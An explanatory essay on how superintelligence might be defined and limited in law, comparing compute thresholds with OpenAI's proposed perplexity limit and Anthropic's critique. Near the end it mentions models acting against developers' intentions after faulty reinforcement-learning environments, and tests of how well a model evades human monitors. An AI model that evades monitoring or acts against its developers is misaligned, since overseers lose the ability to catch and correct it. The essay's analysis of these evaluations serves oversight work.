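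In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a few weeks earlier. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these features: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly let it escape human control.

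These definitions cover different systems. A system that matched people at most tasks, worked alone for months and could rewrite itself would be a superintelligence under the bill, but not for the signatories, who require it to significantly outperform all humans. Most people would call it general AI. A system that outperformed everyone at everything but could only answer one question at a time would meet the signatories' definition and might fall outside the bill.

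The 2026 documents that use the word don't help distinguish the two. On September 29 President Trump made his proposed renaming official policy, with an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a voluntary agreement about internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" in this sense covers every AI system, so an official could easily tell that a system falls under it.

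A ban on developing superintelligence has to apply before superintelligence exists, so it needs a definition that lets officials tell, before or during training, whether a system will count as superintelligent.

| Definition | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | only a forecast | only a guess from unfinished versions |
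| Hawley and Blumenthal: long autonomy, human level in most domains, possible self-modification | only a forecast | partly, by testing for each feature |
| "Super intelligence" in the 2026 order: any AI | yes | yes |
| More than a set amount of computing | yes, from the plans | yes, from the equipment in use |

Testing an unfinished model can mislead an official because much of its ability may develop late in training. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. A model that looks harmless after pretraining may write excellent attack software after reinforcement learning.

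Computing is much easier to check. A common approximation for the number of operations in pretraining is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces it learns from. A developer who plans a trillion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text will need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An official can also work from the equipment. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ after about 29 days.

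Legislators have mostly set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to have systems evaluated before release if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

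The word "superintelligence" plays a different part in the American bill, under which officials would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, if it seems likely to arise. It is sensible for a law to state its purpose in vague terms and use something measurable for enforcement. Speed limits are meant to prevent dangerous driving, for example, but the police measure speed. The vaguer idea of dangerous driving explains why there is a limit and when to change it. Similarly, no inspector could apply the October statement's wording directly, but this isn't a fatal objection, because its signatories are calling for a law that somebody would still have to write.

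Computing is an imperfect stand-in for ability, however, because developers learn to achieve the same results with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a model could match the first 10²⁶-operation systems with a ninth of the operations and stay far below the limit. In November 2026, this weakness led OpenAI's supporters and critics to discuss another number.

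### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin reports that they recommend perplexity as a measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, concludes that this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, though an agreed measure would be a start.

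OpenAI's chief scientist defends the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of AI's abilities come from one simple process, training a model to predict (or equivalently to compress) a very large body of data. Progress at prediction should therefore be a good guide to progress in AI.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

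perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose two models read a line of a program, "return total / count", and give these probabilities to its four tokens:

| Actual token | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| total | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| / | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| count | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| **Perplexity** | 2.83 | 1.88 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 1.04 | 0.63 |

P's probabilities multiply to 1/64, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, P is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Q predicts better, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or just loss.

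OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures. If the figures are natural logarithms, they can be converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
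|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative abilities, still to come |

A rise from 40% to 47% looks small for the difference between GPT-4 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics. But the same difference, 0.15 nats per token, means that the better model assigns a thousand-token text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high. Neither figure measures how much more intelligent the better model is.

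### Where are people on this scale?

A rule that limits AI relative to human ability needs a measure of human level, and perplexity doesn't provide a useful one. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that people predicted the next token worse than even a fairly small model from the GPT-3 family. Treating low perplexity as intelligence would therefore imply that machines overtook people before ChatGPT existed.

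Justifying a limit at 0.70 would therefore require knowing which abilities appear at that level. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's graph. OpenAI can say in hindsight that mathematical ability rose sharply at about 0.76, but nobody can infer from that what a model at 0.70 will be able to do to its safeguards.

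Nobody knows the lowest possible value either, since some of what people write is unpredictable however clever the reader. If the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has closed half of the remaining gap. If it is 0.30, the same improvement closes only 17% of the gap. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown minimum among four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Another is that laboratories' figures are hard to compare.

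One reason is that models divide up text differently. Suppose one company's model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 on each, for a total of 900. A rival's model splits it into 800 longer tokens with a loss of 1.10 on each, for a total of 880. The rival's model predicts the document better but has a worse score per token. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen.

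### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss figures. Kaplan argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate, and that limiting it would push companies towards riskier methods.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is strong. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, by OpenAI's figures, there was also little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Few people who used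 both would say they were equally capable.

Manipulation would be easy too. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and such a model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. If its log-perplexity would otherwise be 0.76, it rises to

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.89.

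This is close to GPT-4's value, although the model can still do nearly everything it could before. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes to the training data could have a similar effect.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

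The two companies disagree less than the words "proposal" and "objection" suggest. Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to track loss alongside other things. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than some alternatives. Developers could set one limit on loss and another on ability after all training, and stop at whichever they reached first. Someone would still have to choose the two limits, but wouldn't have to decide how to weigh prediction against test scores.

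Like perplexity, Kaplan's index can't measure how far a model is beyond human level. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is a difference between two models, and neither score measures how far a model is from the best mathematician or the best laboratory.

Two of the measures that Kaplan wants to add, as 凤凰网 reports them, avoid this problem by tracking particular abilities. One is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the other is how well a model can evade monitoring. Monitoring matters to OpenAI too, since Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Evaluators can test evasion by having a model attempt forbidden actions while human monitors try to catch it with their usual tools. If the model usually escaped detection, that would be a reason to stop, even if it failed at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs.
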